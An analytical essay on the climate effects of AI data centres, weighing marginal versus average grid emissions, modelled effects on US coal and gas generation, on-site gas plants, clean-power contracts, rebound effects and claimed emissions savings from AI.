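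A critic could reply that the damage is happening now while the gains are potential, and that the people who breathe the pollution may not share in them. Muller estimates that Texas and Virginia bear 30% of the damage. But his method gives the kind of answer Joshi asked for, because data centres would count as a serious problem wherever the harm comes close to the value of what they do, whatever their share of the world's emissions.

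## What new demand does to power grids

The Harvard count assigned each data centre a share of its regional grid's pollution in proportion to the electricity it used. Analysts call this average emissions. It is a reasonable way to divide up existing pollution, but it doesn't show how much less there would be if the data centre had never been built. That requires comparing the grid's emissions with and without the new demand. The difference is the demand's marginal emissions, and most of the dispute over AI's growth is about how large those emissions are.

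### One terawatt-hour

A new data centre that uses one TWh of electricity a year draws about 114 megawatts day and night. At the US average of roughly 370 grams of CO2 per kWh, its share of the grid's emissions is about 370,000 tonnes a year.

The marginal figure depends on which power plant responds to the new demand. Grid operators generally run the plants with the lowest running costs first. Wind, solar, nuclear and hydro plants cost very little to run, so they are usually producing all they can. When demand rises, the operator calls on a gas or coal plant with spare capacity.

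*U.S. Energy-Related Carbon Dioxide Emissions, 2025* (2026), from the US government's Energy Information Administration, shows how CO2 emissions change when coal and gas plants generate more or less electricity. Coal plants generated 85 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024 and emitted 78 million tonnes more CO2, or about 0.92 million tonnes per TWh. Gas plants generated 64 TWh less and emitted 23 million tonnes less, or about 0.36 million tonnes per TWh. The usual round figures are 1 million tonnes per TWh for coal and 0.4 million for gas.

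| How the grid meets one extra TWh | CO2 |
|---|---|
| Average share of the US grid | 0.37 million tonnes |
| Existing gas plants run harder | about 0.4 million tonnes |
| Existing coal plants run harder | 0.9–1 million tonnes |
| Developers build new solar for it | almost none |
| Developers build new solar for it that would otherwise have replaced coal | 0.9–1 million tonnes |

The "almost none" for new solar holds only over a whole year, since at night the data centre still uses other plants' power.

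The last row is the critics' answer to the row above it. Slow Boring, a politics newsletter that mostly defends data centres, agrees with the critics on this point. It argues that even if renewables supplied much of the power for some new use of electricity, they would take up sunny or windy land, transmission lines and construction capacity that could have been used to replace existing fossil fuel plants.

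Which of the two solar rows is right depends on what limits construction. If developers are short of customers, the data centre pays for a solar farm that nobody else would have built, and the added emissions are close to zero. If they are short of grid connections, crews or sites, the data centre's solar farm takes the place of one that would have been built for someone else, and a coal plant keeps running.

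Emissions from a person who only chats stay small even if coal supplies all the electricity. The light user's 2.6 kWh a year emits about one kilogram at the average rate and 2.4 kilograms with coal. For a programmer who uses 1,700 kWh a year through coding agents, coal raises emissions from about 600 kilograms to 1,600. For the whole industry, the difference is tens of millions of tonnes.

### Does it matter that AI is new?

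Masley thinks that treating AI as special because it is new gives older polluters an excuse. In *Do data centers only seem bad for the climate*, he argues that the climate responds only to the total CO2 in the air, whichever industry or building it came from. This year's emissions from cement kilns will be as new to the atmosphere as a data centre's, but people treat older industries as a permanent background because they have been around for so long. He says paper production emits significantly more than data centres, but he doubts that anyone has talked about it much lately. He expects that if people thought of every industry as open to change, data centres would stop standing out, and cars, livestock and badly managed buildings would look like the main problems.

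A reply under the post, apparently by Masley, adds that other sectors, including meat, are also growing, and that cuts should be made where they achieve the most.

He could also use the marginal method to make a further argument, which he doesn't make there. Marginal emissions apply to existing demand as well as new demand. If Americans used one TWh less on tumble dryers, the same gas or coal plants would run less, and the saving in emissions would be about the same as if the data centre had never opened. So a critic who counts AI's electricity at the emissions rate for coal and tumble dryers' at the grid average is measuring them by different methods.

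The argument for focusing on new demand is that utilities, investors and governments decide what to build and what to close based on changes in demand, and existing uses such as tumble dryers are already in the forecast. In *Data centers are slowing America's shift away from coal*, Bittle writes that American electricity use had been flat for decades before the AI boom, and that many utilities had planned to retire old coal plants on the assumption that it would stay flat. Slow Boring gives the example of a plan written in 2019 for reaching 100% clean electricity in 30 years. Even if developers build every clean plant in the plan, the country falls short because it is using more power than the plan allowed for. Fleming and Su's calculation for 2035 relies on the same reasoning.

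Slow Boring doesn't conclude that the data centres should go, because it considers reasoning backwards from targets a mistake. It gives the example of a "National Cancer Shield" that needs 100 TWh a year and prevents every cancer in America. It argues that the country would build the power plants, many of them burning gas, and would be right to accept the extra warming. AI is not a cancer shield, but on this view a useful new technology still raises the amount of CO2 worth emitting. The newsletter acknowledges that the benefits would go mostly to Americans while much of the harm would fall on people in the tropics, and it proposes that data centres pay a carbon tax.

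Masley is right that a tonne of CO2 does the same harm whoever emits it. A data centre isn't worse than a cement works with the same emissions just because it is new. Critics go too far when they excuse older demand or count all data centre use as new. Much of that use has little to do with AI and has been in the forecasts for years.

But his argument doesn't answer the point about planning. Each new wind or solar farm can replace some coal or gas power when demand is flat, but when demand grows, new plants have to cover the growth first. This is true of any growing use of electricity, including electric cars, though those replace petrol. Masley's post also relies on an IEA forecast that data centre emissions will peak in 2030. The agency's 2026 analysis projects that they will double by 2035, which seems inconsistent with that forecast.

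It also makes practical sense to look at new demand, because a regulator can attach conditions to a planned building far more easily than to a hundred million tumble dryers already in use.

### The grid with and without data centres

Two economists from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas and one from the University of California, Davis, have tried to measure the marginal effect directly. In *Processing Power*, Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) modelled 3,368 coal, gas and oil generating units and calculated the hourly cost of running each one from fuel prices, maintenance and pollution permits. For each hour from 2021 to the third quarter of 2025, in each of 22 US regions, the model switches on the cheapest available units until they meet the demand that fossil plants actually met. The economists then ran the model again without the data centres' demand. The difference between the two runs is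 their estimate of what data centres added.

Nobody publishes how much of their capacity data centres use, and a third of the sites in the economists' data don't disclose their capacity. So they tried four assumptions about power use. The highest is that every site draws full power all the time, which they call highly unlikely. The two middle ones use reported rates for different types of site, and the lowest is half the mid-range power.

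By 2025, data centres were adding between 5 and 16 million tons of CO2 a month, or roughly 60 to 190 million a year. Since the low case uses half the power of the middle one, the middle case should be around 120 million a year. That is nearly twice the 63 million tonnes that average accounting gives for all American data centres in 2024. Some of the gap is a year's growth, but most of it arises because the average method assigns data centres a share of nuclear, wind and solar power, while the model assigns them none. Muller's estimate of the damage done by American data centres also used regional average rates, as Kay and colleagues note, so a marginal estimate would probably be higher.

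The extra power came almost entirely from gas in New England and California, while coal played an important part in much of the upper Midwest.

Data centres also raised the wholesale price, which is what utilities pay generators, by 2% to 6% on average nationwide. In the region covering Virginia and the Carolinas, the price rose by about $5 per megawatt-hour, or more than 10%, in the mid-range cases. Texas has the second-most data centre capacity, but its increase was less than $1, probably because developers there have added new supply faster than anywhere else in the country. The total cost of running the fossil plants rose by 5% to 15% in 2025, depending on the assumption and the season. The increases were larger in spring and autumn, when operators shut plants for maintenance and have fewer cheap ones to run.

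The model tracks real power plants fairly well. The correlation between simulated and actual output is 0.63 hour by hour and 0.86 over a year. Its main weakness is that wind, solar, nuclear and hydro output is the same in the runs with and without data centres, so coal and gas must supply all the data centres' power. Without data centres, American developers might have built fewer solar farms, which would make the model's estimate too high. Utilities might also have closed more coal plants, which would make it too low.

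In Kay and colleagues' model, added emissions rise with data centre demand however many solar farms developers connect. The steady rise in added emissions therefore doesn't show whether demand has outpaced new renewables, although Kay and colleagues take the rise as a sign that it has.

The model also subtracts all data centres, including those built long before ChatGPT, so its estimate doesn't measure the effect of AI's growth alone.

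Kay and colleagues base their 2028 projections on announced plans for power plants and data centres. In the mid-range cases, they assume that companies complete only 60% of the new data centre capacity, and added emissions still exceed 20 million tons a month. If companies build everything and run it at full capacity, added emissions reach 45 to 50 million tons a month, and some regions don't have enough power plants to meet demand in many hours. Wholesale prices rise by about 20% with moderate building and 50% in the highest case. Costs rise further if developers build only a quarter or half of the planned solar and no more wind.

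### Before 2030 and after

Rhodium Group, an American research firm, modelled how the grid changes when power companies can build in response to new demand. *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (Carter, King and colleagues, 2026) compares two scenarios. In the firm's own forecast, data centre demand nearly doubles between 2024 and 2030, when it takes 10% of American generation. In the faster-growth scenario, that share reaches 14% in 2030 and 18% in 2035. The firm ran both scenarios under three sets of assumptions about fuel prices and the cost of clean technology.

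In the baseline, new clean plants cover all the growth in electricity demand through 2030, including from data centres, and also replace much of the coal that retires. If demand rises above the baseline, developers can build little more by 2030 than they would have anyway, because grid connections have long queues and gas turbines are scarce. Existing gas and coal plants therefore run more, and meet 55% to 85% of the extra demand.

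That range of 55% to 85% is fossil fuels' share of the demand above the baseline, not of all the electricity AI uses. Each additional data centre in the next few years will therefore run mostly on fossil fuels, even while the grid as a whole gets cleaner.

By 2035, developers have had time to build new capacity. If clean technology gets cheap quickly and fossil fuels stay expensive, solar makes up most of the response, and the extra demand more than doubles the solar that developers add each year. If gas is very cheap and clean technology stays expensive, they build gas plants. The table shows the range of results across the assumptions.

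| US power sector emissions, million tonnes CO2e | Baseline demand | Higher data centre demand |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,389 | 1,389 |
| 2030 | 1,104–1,164 | 1,235–1,274 |
| 2035 | 1,024–1,160 | 1,085–1,308 |

Higher demand raises emissions in 2035 by 6% to 13% over the baseline, but they are still lower than in 2024. Defenders of AI can cite this table as evidence that the power sector gets cleaner even with a much larger AI boom, while critics can point out that the boom cancels part of the improvement, more than half of it in the worst case.

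The baseline may already be too optimistic. Carter and colleagues assume normal conditions for power developers, but they note that the Trump administration's trade policy and its attempts to slow wind and solar have made conditions far from normal. They project that emissions will fall for the rest of the decade, but emissions rose in 2025.

### What happened in the United States in 2025

Gaffney and King (2026) estimate in *Preliminary US Greenhouse Gas Emissions Estimates for 2025* that American greenhouse gas emissions grew by 2.4% in 2025 after two years of decline. The EIA's later accounts, which cover only CO2 from energy, show a 2% increase, or 115 million tonnes. Critics of AI often point to 2025 because the power sector accounted for half of the increase and coal generation rose by 13%.

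A good part of the rest was due to the weather. The winter was much colder than the one before, so homes and businesses burned more gas, propane and oil for heating. Direct emissions from homes and commercial buildings rose by 44 million tonnes, almost none of it because of data centres.

The power sector needs a closer look. These are the EIA's figures for how generation changed:

| Source | Change in generation | Change in CO2 |
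|---|---|---|
| Coal | +85 TWh | +78 million tonnes |
| Gas | −64 TWh | −23 million tonnes |
| Solar | +75 TWh | – |
| Wind | +12 TWh | – |
| All sources | +119 TWh | +58 million tonnes |

Coal plants generated an extra 85 TWh, of which 64 TWh made up for a fall in gas generation and 21 TWh met higher demand. At the emission rates given earlier, replacing gas with coal added about 36 million tonnes of emissions, and the other 21 TWh added about 19 million. So roughly two thirds of the increase in the power sector's emissions came from switching from gas to coal.

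Gaffney and King attribute that change mainly to the price of gas, which rose 58% from a very low level in 2024. Cold weather increased demand for gas heating, and American companies exported more liquefied gas. Gaffney told the energy news site Latitude Media that the year's emissions were "part signal, part noise". He called the weather noise and the power sector signal, "completely a story of how the grid is choosing to meet load growth". That claim goes further than his own report, because the gas price spike and the cold winter that contributed to it are also noise.

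Data centres' share of the 119 TWh increase is uncertain. If American data centres' electricity use grew by 17%, the worldwide rate, they added about 34 TWh to the 200 they used in 2024, which is a little under 30% of the increase. Their use would have had to grow by 30% to account for half of the increase. Without those 34 TWh, and with the same wind and solar output, power stations would have emitted about 12 million tonnes less if gas plants had cut back, or 31 million less if coal plants had. That is a fifth to a half of the increase in the power sector's emissions, and a tenth to a quarter of the increase in national emissions. If data centres' use grew by 30%, the reduction would be 22 to 55 million tonnes.

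Federal orders explain much less. The Energy Department used emergency powers to stop about eight coal plants from closing on schedule, and Gaffney and King describe the effect on coal generation as modest. Bittle found that these plants were running less than before President Trump took office. One of them, the J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan, generated less in each of the last three quarters than in the same quarter a year earlier, because cheaper power was available.

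The most striking local evidence comes from Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres. Utilities there almost doubled their coal generation in 2025, which Bittle attributes to data centres. This is plausible and fits the large price effect that Kay and colleagues found in the same region. But Bittle also reports that nearly every state outside the West generated more coal power that year, including many with few data centres. Expensive gas pushed all of these states towards coal, and nobody has separated its effect in Virginia from that of data centres.

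### Coal plants that stay open

Data centres can also delay the closure of coal plants, which affects emissions over several years. Utilities retired 2.5 gigawatts of coal capacity from January through November 2025, compared with 4.5 in 2024 and an average of nearly 9 a year since 2020. Gaffney and King say utilities delayed closures partly to meet rising demand and partly because of the federal orders.

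EESI, a Washington institute that briefs Congress on energy, counted 15 coal plants whose owners had postponed announced closures. Together the plants emitted almost 65 million tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2023. That total overstates the effect of the delay, because other sources would have had to replace the plants' power. If gas had replaced it, closing the plants would have saved about 40 million tonnes a year, and only for as long as the delay lasts. Some would probably have stayed open for a while anyway.

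Forecasts suggest more delays to come. In PJM, the grid that runs from New Jersey to Illinois and includes Virginia, planners expect summer peak demand to rise by 32 gigawatts, or 20%, according to MIT Climate Portal's *Flexible Data Centers and the Grid* (2025). A utility that expects that much growth has good reason to keep an old plant, even one it seldom runs. Steve Piper, a research director at S&P Global Energy quoted by Bittle, still expects coal to decline in the long run but thinks the AI boom will slow that decline.

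### Gas plants built for data centres

A gas plant built to serve a single data centre is the clearest case of additional emissions. The company would not have built it otherwise, so analysts don't have to estimate which plant on the grid raised its output to meet the demand.

Developers are planning many such plants because a grid connection can take years. The 99 plants that Day and Chediak analysed have a combined capacity of 126 gigawatts. Running at a typical 60% of capacity, they would emit about 318 million tonnes of CO2 a year. Two projects in west Texas, one backed by Amazon and one that Chevron is building for Microsoft, could together emit up to 45 million tonnes. That is nearly half as much as Washington state, where Amazon and Microsoft have their headquarters. Spokespeople for the two companies say their climate goals haven't changed.

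Other emissions estimates are higher. Environmental Integrity Project's *The Power Behind AI* (2026) lists at least 74 plants that could emit 662 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. The 99 plants would emit about 530 million tonnes even if they ran nonstop, so the campaign group must be counting larger plants, higher emission rates or other gases as well.

In *Musk's fossil data centres are undoing Tesla's climate benefit*, Joshi cites an estimate that about 100 gigawatts of planned on-site gas capacity would raise total US emissions by 27%. That can't be right, because even running non-stop at the emission rate Day and Chediak used, 100 gigawatts would emit about 420 million tonnes a year, equal to 28% of the power sector's emissions but less than 9% of the country's.

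All these totals assume that developers finish everything they have proposed. If only the fifth of projects that the IEA found under way go ahead, and they are typical in size, they would emit about 64 million tonnes a year, raising power sector emissions by about 4%. But the projects that go ahead will be hard to reverse. In *AI data centres are fuelling climate destruction*, an interview with Nellist, Joshi worries that people will see most of the plans collapse, decide that the bubble has burst and stop paying attention, while several gigawatts of new gas plants keep running even if the data centres beside them close.

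A shortage of large gas turbines makes the plants dirtier. The wait for one is now five to seven years, about twice as long as a couple of years ago, according to New Labor Forum's *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust* (2026). Developers who can't wait buy simpler, less efficient turbines that waste the heat a modern plant would use to generate more power. At Day and Chediak's rate, these emit about 0.48 million tonnes per TWh, a third more than the average gas plant. That is still about half as much as coal, so an on-site gas plant may do less harm to the climate than a grid connection that makes an old coal plant run more.

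Utilities are also building gas plants that supply data centres through the grid, and these don't appear in the counts of on-site projects. Entergy, which supplies Louisiana, is building three for a single Meta data centre. Other customers can also use power from such plants, which is a benefit if they replace coal but a problem if they keep running for decades after the data centre has closed.

### Do clean-power contracts add anything?

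Technology companies answer that they buy a great deal of clean electricity. By one count that Carter and colleagues cite, American companies of all kinds contracted to buy around 130 gigawatts of clean capacity between 2014 and 2025, equal to at least 4% of the country's generation. Such contracts produce the low market-based emissions figures that companies like to publish, including Google's 0.03 grams per prompt.

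A contract to buy power from a wind or solar farm helps the climate only if it is additional, meaning that the farm would not have existed without the buyer. If the farm would have existed anyway, the contract only changes who gets credit for its power, and everyone else on the grid is left with a dirtier mix than their bills might suggest.

Joshi thinks relabelling is common. The weakest form is the renewable energy certificate, which a solar farm sells separately from its electricity. He says certificates helped about ten years ago, when wind and solar needed the extra income to attract investors, but no longer do because renewables are now so much cheaper. Microsoft came to a similar view of some of its own certificates and stopped using the "non-additional" kind.

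Long-term contracts with a particular project are better, but not always by much. Joshi cites eight deals in Australia that Amazon announced in 2026. Amazon told the *Guardian* that all but one were for new projects, but the exception, the second stage of the Golden Plains wind farm in Victoria, supplies about 60% of the energy. Its developer had been working on it since the 2010s and, by Joshi's account, committed to it in 2022, so a contract signed four years later can't have prompted that decision.

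A defender of Amazon could say that the other seven projects are new, and that developers will start more wind farms if they know such buyers exist. Such contracts do guarantee a project income, which makes it easier to borrow. Carter and colleagues think that some of the clean capacity they project for the next decade will probably result directly from technology companies' purchases. They add that the companies' investments in advanced nuclear and geothermal plants may matter more in the long run, though nobody can yet measure how much.

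Both arguments rest on cases and plausible reasoning rather than a count of which contracts added supply. Carter and colleagues' scenarios suggest that the answer changes with time. Before 2030, while queues and shortages limit what developers can build, a company that contracts with a solar farm will often take power that would otherwise have gone to someone else, so the worst row of the one-TWh table is the better guide. After 2030, when developers can build in response to demand, a contract is much more likely to add supply.

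Timing within the day also matters, because data centres run through the evening, when solar output disappears and people come home and cook. Joshi cites a report for Australia's Clean Energy Finance Corporation, a government-owned investor, which found that data centres there would lead to more gas generation and some more coal. Power prices would rise even if the data centres built their own renewables, because they would still use electricity at the evening peak, when gas is most expensive. A company can avoid this by paying for batteries as well as solar panels, or by using less power in the evening, but a contract that matches its use only over a whole year gives it no reason to do either.

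## Whether efficiency and savings elsewhere offset the growth

AI's growing demand for electricity might do less harm than it seems to, because developers keep finding ways to run models on less energy and people may use AI in ways that cut emissions elsewhere. Defenders of AI rely on both arguments, which critics doubt.

### Less energy per task, more in total

The IEA estimates that the energy AI uses per task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, a faster improvement than any other in the history of energy. *The environmental impact of ICT* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) notes that Google reported an even larger cut for its median Gemini prompt, 33-fold in one year. Yet electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025.

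Suppose a company's AI does 1,000 tasks a day at 1 Wh each, or 1,000 Wh in total. A year later each task takes 0.1 Wh, but the company handles 15,000 tasks a day, so the total is 1,500 Wh, or 50% more. These numbers are invented, but they fit the IEA's figures of a tenfold fall in energy per task and a 50% rise in electricity, which together imply about fifteen times as much AI use. The IEA says the number of active users tripled, so each would be using AI about five times as much. In practice, some of the electricity is used for training, and much of the extra use is probably heavier tasks rather than more short answers.

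If use had stayed at 1,000 tasks, the company would have saved 900 Wh. The rebound effect is the share of an expected saving that greater use cancels. Here the extra 14,000 tasks use 1,400 Wh, so the rebound is 1,400 divided by 900, or 156%. A rebound above 100% is called Jevons' paradox, after the English economist William Stanley Jevons. He observed in 1865 that coal consumption had risen as steam engines became more efficient, because coal became worth using in more places. *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) quotes him calling it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to expect economical use of fuel to reduce consumption.

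But the 156% figure is based on the assumption that efficiency caused all the extra use. AI has also become more capable and better known, so use might have grown a lot anyway. The effect of the efficiency gain depends on how much use would have grown without it.

| Tasks a day without the efficiency gain | Energy without the gain | Energy with the gain | Effect of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 Wh | 1,500 Wh | adds 500 Wh |
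| 1,500 | 1,500 Wh | 1,500 Wh | none |
| 6,000 | 6,000 Wh | 1,500 Wh | saves 4,500 Wh |

In the last row, total energy use rises by half even though the rebound is only 17%. A rising total therefore doesn't prove Jevons' paradox. The paradox would apply here only if energy use would have grown by less than 50% without the efficiency gain.

### Does efficiency drive the growth?

Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, argue that efficiency alone won't reduce AI's environmental harm, because companies that sell AI want to sell more of it. They cite Nvidia's shipments of 3.7 million AI chips in 2024, over a million more than the year before, even though each generation of chips is more efficient. They also describe less direct rebounds. For example, people may buy a new phone to get AI features that their old one can't run, and AI-targeted advertising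 may persuade them to buy more.

The chip shipments show that demand is rising, but not that efficiency is the reason. Luccioni and colleagues caution that Jevons' paradox oversimplifies how technologies spread, and they point out that forecasts of runaway energy use during the dot-com boom were wrong.

The record since then favoured the optimists, at least until recently. Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) report in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* that computing in the world's data centres grew by 550% between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use grew by about 6%. By 2022, efficiency gains were already offsetting less of the growth. Rottenberg and colleagues cite growth of 340% in workloads and 20% to 70% in energy use from 2015 to 2022.

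Wiesner and colleagues think the earlier pattern won't return. A rebound occurs only if demand responds to an efficiency gain, and demand for earlier services such as search and video eventually levelled off because people have only so much time. Reasoning models give better answers the longer they compute, so a company can always use an efficiency gain to run them for longer. Wiesner and colleagues also argue that efficiency gains are running out, since the biggest data centres have almost no overhead left to cut and chips are getting harder to improve. That is hard to reconcile with a tenfold improvement every year, much of which comes from software. Their argument about demand is stronger, and it applies especially to agents.

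A reader commenting on Masley's post on the subject argues against a strong rebound, in which efficiency lowers prices and people use more AI as a result. The reader says electricity is only about 10% of the cost of running AI chips, so saving energy barely lowers the price. The argument holds for a chip that simply draws less power. But software that gets ten times as many answers from the same chip also cuts the hardware cost of each answer, which could lower prices a great deal.

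The Chinese company DeepSeek's release of an unusually cheap model in January 2025 was an early test of whether efficiency would offset growth. Shares in American technology companies fell, partly because investors thought AI might need less hardware than they had expected. According to Michigan Public (2025), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded "Jevons paradox strikes again!" and predicted that AI use would "skyrocket", though he had an obvious reason to reassure investors. Philip Hanser, an economics lecturer quoted by Northeastern University (2025), was sure that greater use would cancel some of the savings but did not know whether it would cancel all of them. Since then the largest technology companies' capital spending has passed $400 billion a year, and the IEA expects it to rise another 75% in 2026. That fits Nadella's prediction, but the companies might have spent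 as much without DeepSeek.

Economists would settle the question by measuring how much use rises when the price falls and nothing else changes. If AI's price fell in line with its energy use, Jevons' paradox would require a 1% price cut to raise use by more than 1%. The fifteenfold growth in the example implies a rise of about 1.2%, if falling prices caused all the growth. Researchers could test this by tracking use after a developer cuts the price of a model without improving it. They would have to subtract customers who switched from a rival, and they would need to know the energy used as well as the number of requests. Companies have this information but publish little of it.

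### Five tests for a claim of efficiency

*Plateau That Never Comes* (Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) proposes five tests that a company would have to pass before it could call its growth sustainable. It doesn't measure the rebound.

1. Metric: has the total fallen, or only the amount per prompt or per unit of computing?
2. Boundary: does the figure include hardware, water, waste and local effects?
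3. Reinvestment: did the company use the savings to do more computing?
4. Burden shifting: has the harm fallen, or has it moved to another place, time or stage of production?
5. Governance: does any binding rule turn efficiency into a lower total?

Google reported that it got over six times as much computing from each unit of electricity as five years earlier, but its data centres' electricity use still grew 27% in 2024. Gujral and colleagues found that none of the reports from Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon's cloud business and the data centre operator Equinix claims that the company's total will level off. In their view, a company's claims begin to work as greenwashing when those claims fail all five tests and the company still presents itself as sustainable.

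The tests are useful against anyone who offers a smaller figure per prompt as proof that AI's footprint is shrinking. But the first test covers only an industry's own footprint, so almost any growing industry, including solar panel manufacturing, would fail it no matter how useful its products are.

Masley argues in *Jevons' Paradox* that if AI becomes more efficient and is then used so much more that its total emissions rise, this is bad for the climate only if AI causes more emissions than it prevents. He gives the example of solar panels. As panels became cheaper and took less energy to make, the world built so many that total emissions from making them rose. That was good for the climate, because a panel prevents far more emissions than its manufacture causes (he uses a ratio of ten to one as an illustration). He contrasts this with a car that improves from one mile to the gallon to 30.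 Many more people would drive and emissions would rise, with little saved elsewhere. He leans towards thinking that AI will prevent more emissions than it causes.

Masley's logic is sound, but it makes the case for AI depend on savings outside the data centre. Those savings are easy to count for solar panels, because each panel's output replaces other electricity, but for AI they range from a few grams saved on a laptop to forecasts of billions of tonnes.

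### AI in place of a person

Some people argue that AI reduces emissions by doing work that a person would otherwise do. *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI than for humans*, a 2024 study by Tomlinson, Black and colleagues, calculated that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less carbon than a person to write a page of text, and 310 to 2,900 times less to make an illustration.

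Tomlinson and colleagues estimate that a ChatGPT answer emits 2.2 grams of CO2e. Of that, 1.84 grams is the answer's share of training emissions, assuming OpenAI retrained the whole model every month. The paper assumes a human writes at Mark Twain's speed, about 300 words an hour, so a 250-word page takes around 50 minutes. An American's emissions average 15 tonnes a year, or 1.7 kilograms an hour, which gives about 1,400 grams a page. A page by a writer in India comes to 180 grams. An illustration, assumed to take 3.2 hours, comes to 5,500 grams for an American artist.

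In the International Society for Industrial Ecology's *Flawed 'LCA' study on AI gives false impression*, Stefan Pauliuk objected most strongly to the human side of the comparison. A person's annual footprint includes holidays, home heating and public services, which writing a page doesn't cause. He would count only things like food and office space. He also pointed out that people often generate many AI drafts to get one usable page, and that making text easier to produce leads to much more of it. He objected to the method, but still expected AI to have a far smaller footprint per page.

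A stricter test counts only the emissions that would disappear if AI wrote the page. The writer would still eat and heat a home, so the most obvious saving is the laptop's electricity. Tomlinson and colleagues put that at 27 grams a page, assuming a laptop that draws 75 watts. Many draw nearer 20 watts, which would make it about 7 grams. Ten drafts by AI would emit less than 3 grams at Masley's more recent figure of 0.28 grams a prompt. AI can therefore still emit less, but the saving is a few grams or a couple of dozen instead of over a kilogram, and only if the person then uses the laptop less.

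The comparison also depends on what AI replaces. Tomlinson told UC Irvine (2023) that AI compares well with a human collaborator but is "a train wreck" compared with a word processor. Joshi makes a similar complaint about people using chatbots as calculators.

### Savings measured and savings promised

The largest claimed savings come from using AI to run other systems more efficiently. Most are forecasts, though a few are estimates of savings already made.

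| Use of AI | Saving | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Route planning in Google Maps | 3.4% of emissions on average | Google's analysis of its users |
| Five Google products, including Maps | about 26 million tonnes CO2e in 2024 | Google's estimate for a past year |
| Running US commercial buildings | 8–19% of energy use and CO2 by 2050 | forecast |
| Well-documented uses across the economy | over 13 exajoules of energy a year by 2035 | forecast, if wider adoption succeeds |
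| Power, transport and food | 3.2–5.4 billion tonnes CO2e a year by 2035 | forecast, if people apply AI effectively |

The 26 million tonnes would offset about 14% of what the world's data centres emit. However, both estimates of past savings come from Google, and neither is a direct measurement, because both rely on modelling what drivers and households would have done without the product. Luccioni and colleagues contrast the Maps result with research suggesting that automating work and household tasks increases resource use overall, because people spend the time they save on other things.

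The IEA forecasts savings of 13 exajoules (fourth row of the table), which is about 3,600 TWh, or 3% of the energy the world's homes, vehicles and businesses use. That is nearly four times the 950 TWh the agency expects all data centres to use in 2030. But the IEA also estimates that if AI speeds up economic growth, world energy demand will be 1% to 4% higher in 2035 as a result. The increase is no larger because the extra growth would come mostly in rich countries and in services, which use relatively little energy.

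Data centres' 950 TWh is a little under 1% of world energy use. If all these percentages refer to roughly the same total, AI's net effect would lie between a cut of about 1% and a rise of about 2%. This calculation is crude because fast adoption would probably raise both the savings and the growth, and the 3% assumes that companies overcome a lack of digital skills, scattered data and old equipment. The savings can also shrink because greater efficiency encourages more energy use. Masley cites a review by Brockway and colleagues that put this rebound across an economy at typically 50% to 60% of the saving, though in some cases it wiped out the whole saving. At the typical rate, about 6 of the 13 exajoules would remain, which is more than data centres would use but could easily be less than the energy behind the extra growth.

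*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) reaches a gloomier result with DICE, a model that links the economy to the climate. In the model, AI makes the economy grow but also adds energy-hungry equipment, which raises annual emissions in 2100 from 61.8 to 76.2 billion tonnes of CO2, or 23%. The scenario assumes that governments do little about climate change, with a carbon price of $6 a tonne in 2020 that rises 2.5% a year, and emissions end up well above today's even without AI. Policy also matters in the IEA's analysis, where energy policy and technology affect future demand much more than AI-driven growth does.

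The most optimistic estimate is by the economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues. As Masley summarises it, AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 through changes in power, transport and food. That is 9 to 15 times the 350 million tonnes that the IEA projects for data centres that year. Masley also cites an earlier IEA estimate that existing uses of AI could cut energy-related CO2 by about 5%, or some 2 billion tonnes at today's level. Stern and colleagues' estimate is probably higher partly because it includes what people eat, which lies outside the energy system. Even a tenth of their lower figure would nearly offset the projected emissions of data centres. But they estimate what AI could do if people used it well, and nobody has yet observed savings close to this scale.

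Masley overestimates one of the savings. He multiplies the 8% saving forecast for American commercial buildings by 26% of global emissions to get a global saving of at least 2%. But the 26% covers all buildings, as he says later in the same post, and the saving for commercial buildings alone would be much smaller.

Industry groups similarly claim that digital technology prevents up to ten times the emissions it causes. Rottenberg and colleagues object that the groups' reports extrapolate from small studies to the whole world and often lack peer review.

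### AI that finds more oil

AI can also make polluting industries more efficient. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (Kunkel, Campbell-Verduyn and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry analysis suggesting that AI and other digital tools can cut the cost of producing oil and gas by 10% to 20%. Cheaper production can lower prices, raise demand and slow the move to cleaner energy.

Luccioni and colleagues cite a deal in which ExxonMobil would use Microsoft's AI to produce an extra 50,000 barrels of oil a day in Texas and New Mexico. Burning a barrel emits roughly 0.43 tonnes of CO2, so that oil would emit about 8 million tonnes a year, about 30 times as much as all of ChatGPT's prompts, based on Masley's figures. The net effect would be smaller, because some of the oil would replace oil from other producers. Microsoft did not include these emissions in its carbon accounts.

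Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) interviewed two academic experts on the oil and gas industry for *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the German Informatics Society. One described how India's state oil company drilled at three places AI had picked, and all three wells produced. The other worried most that AI would keep oil companies competitive for longer. Both said that AI also helps the industry find methane leaks, but thought that companies mainly use it to produce more. Two interviews can't show how common this is, but they do show that an estimate of what AI could save is incomplete unless it also counts the extra oil and gas.

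### Can chatbots take the credit?

Another reader objects in a comment under Masley's post that generative AI is driving most of the growth in electricity use, while the savings seem to come from other kinds of AI. Route planning and building controls don't need a chatbot, and Google published its Maps analysis in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Drivers would still get the shorter routes if developers stopped building data centres for chatbots.

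Generative AI and other kinds of AI aren't completely separate. Researchers use generative models to propose new materials for clean energy and carbon capture, and different kinds of AI share chips and research. Masley argues for welcoming AI's growth because the more of the grid it uses, the more emissions it probably prevents elsewhere. That may be true of a system that times traffic lights, but there is little reason to expect it of a video generator. Rottenberg and colleagues point out that a large share of AI use, such as entertainment and marketing, isn't meant to help the environment.

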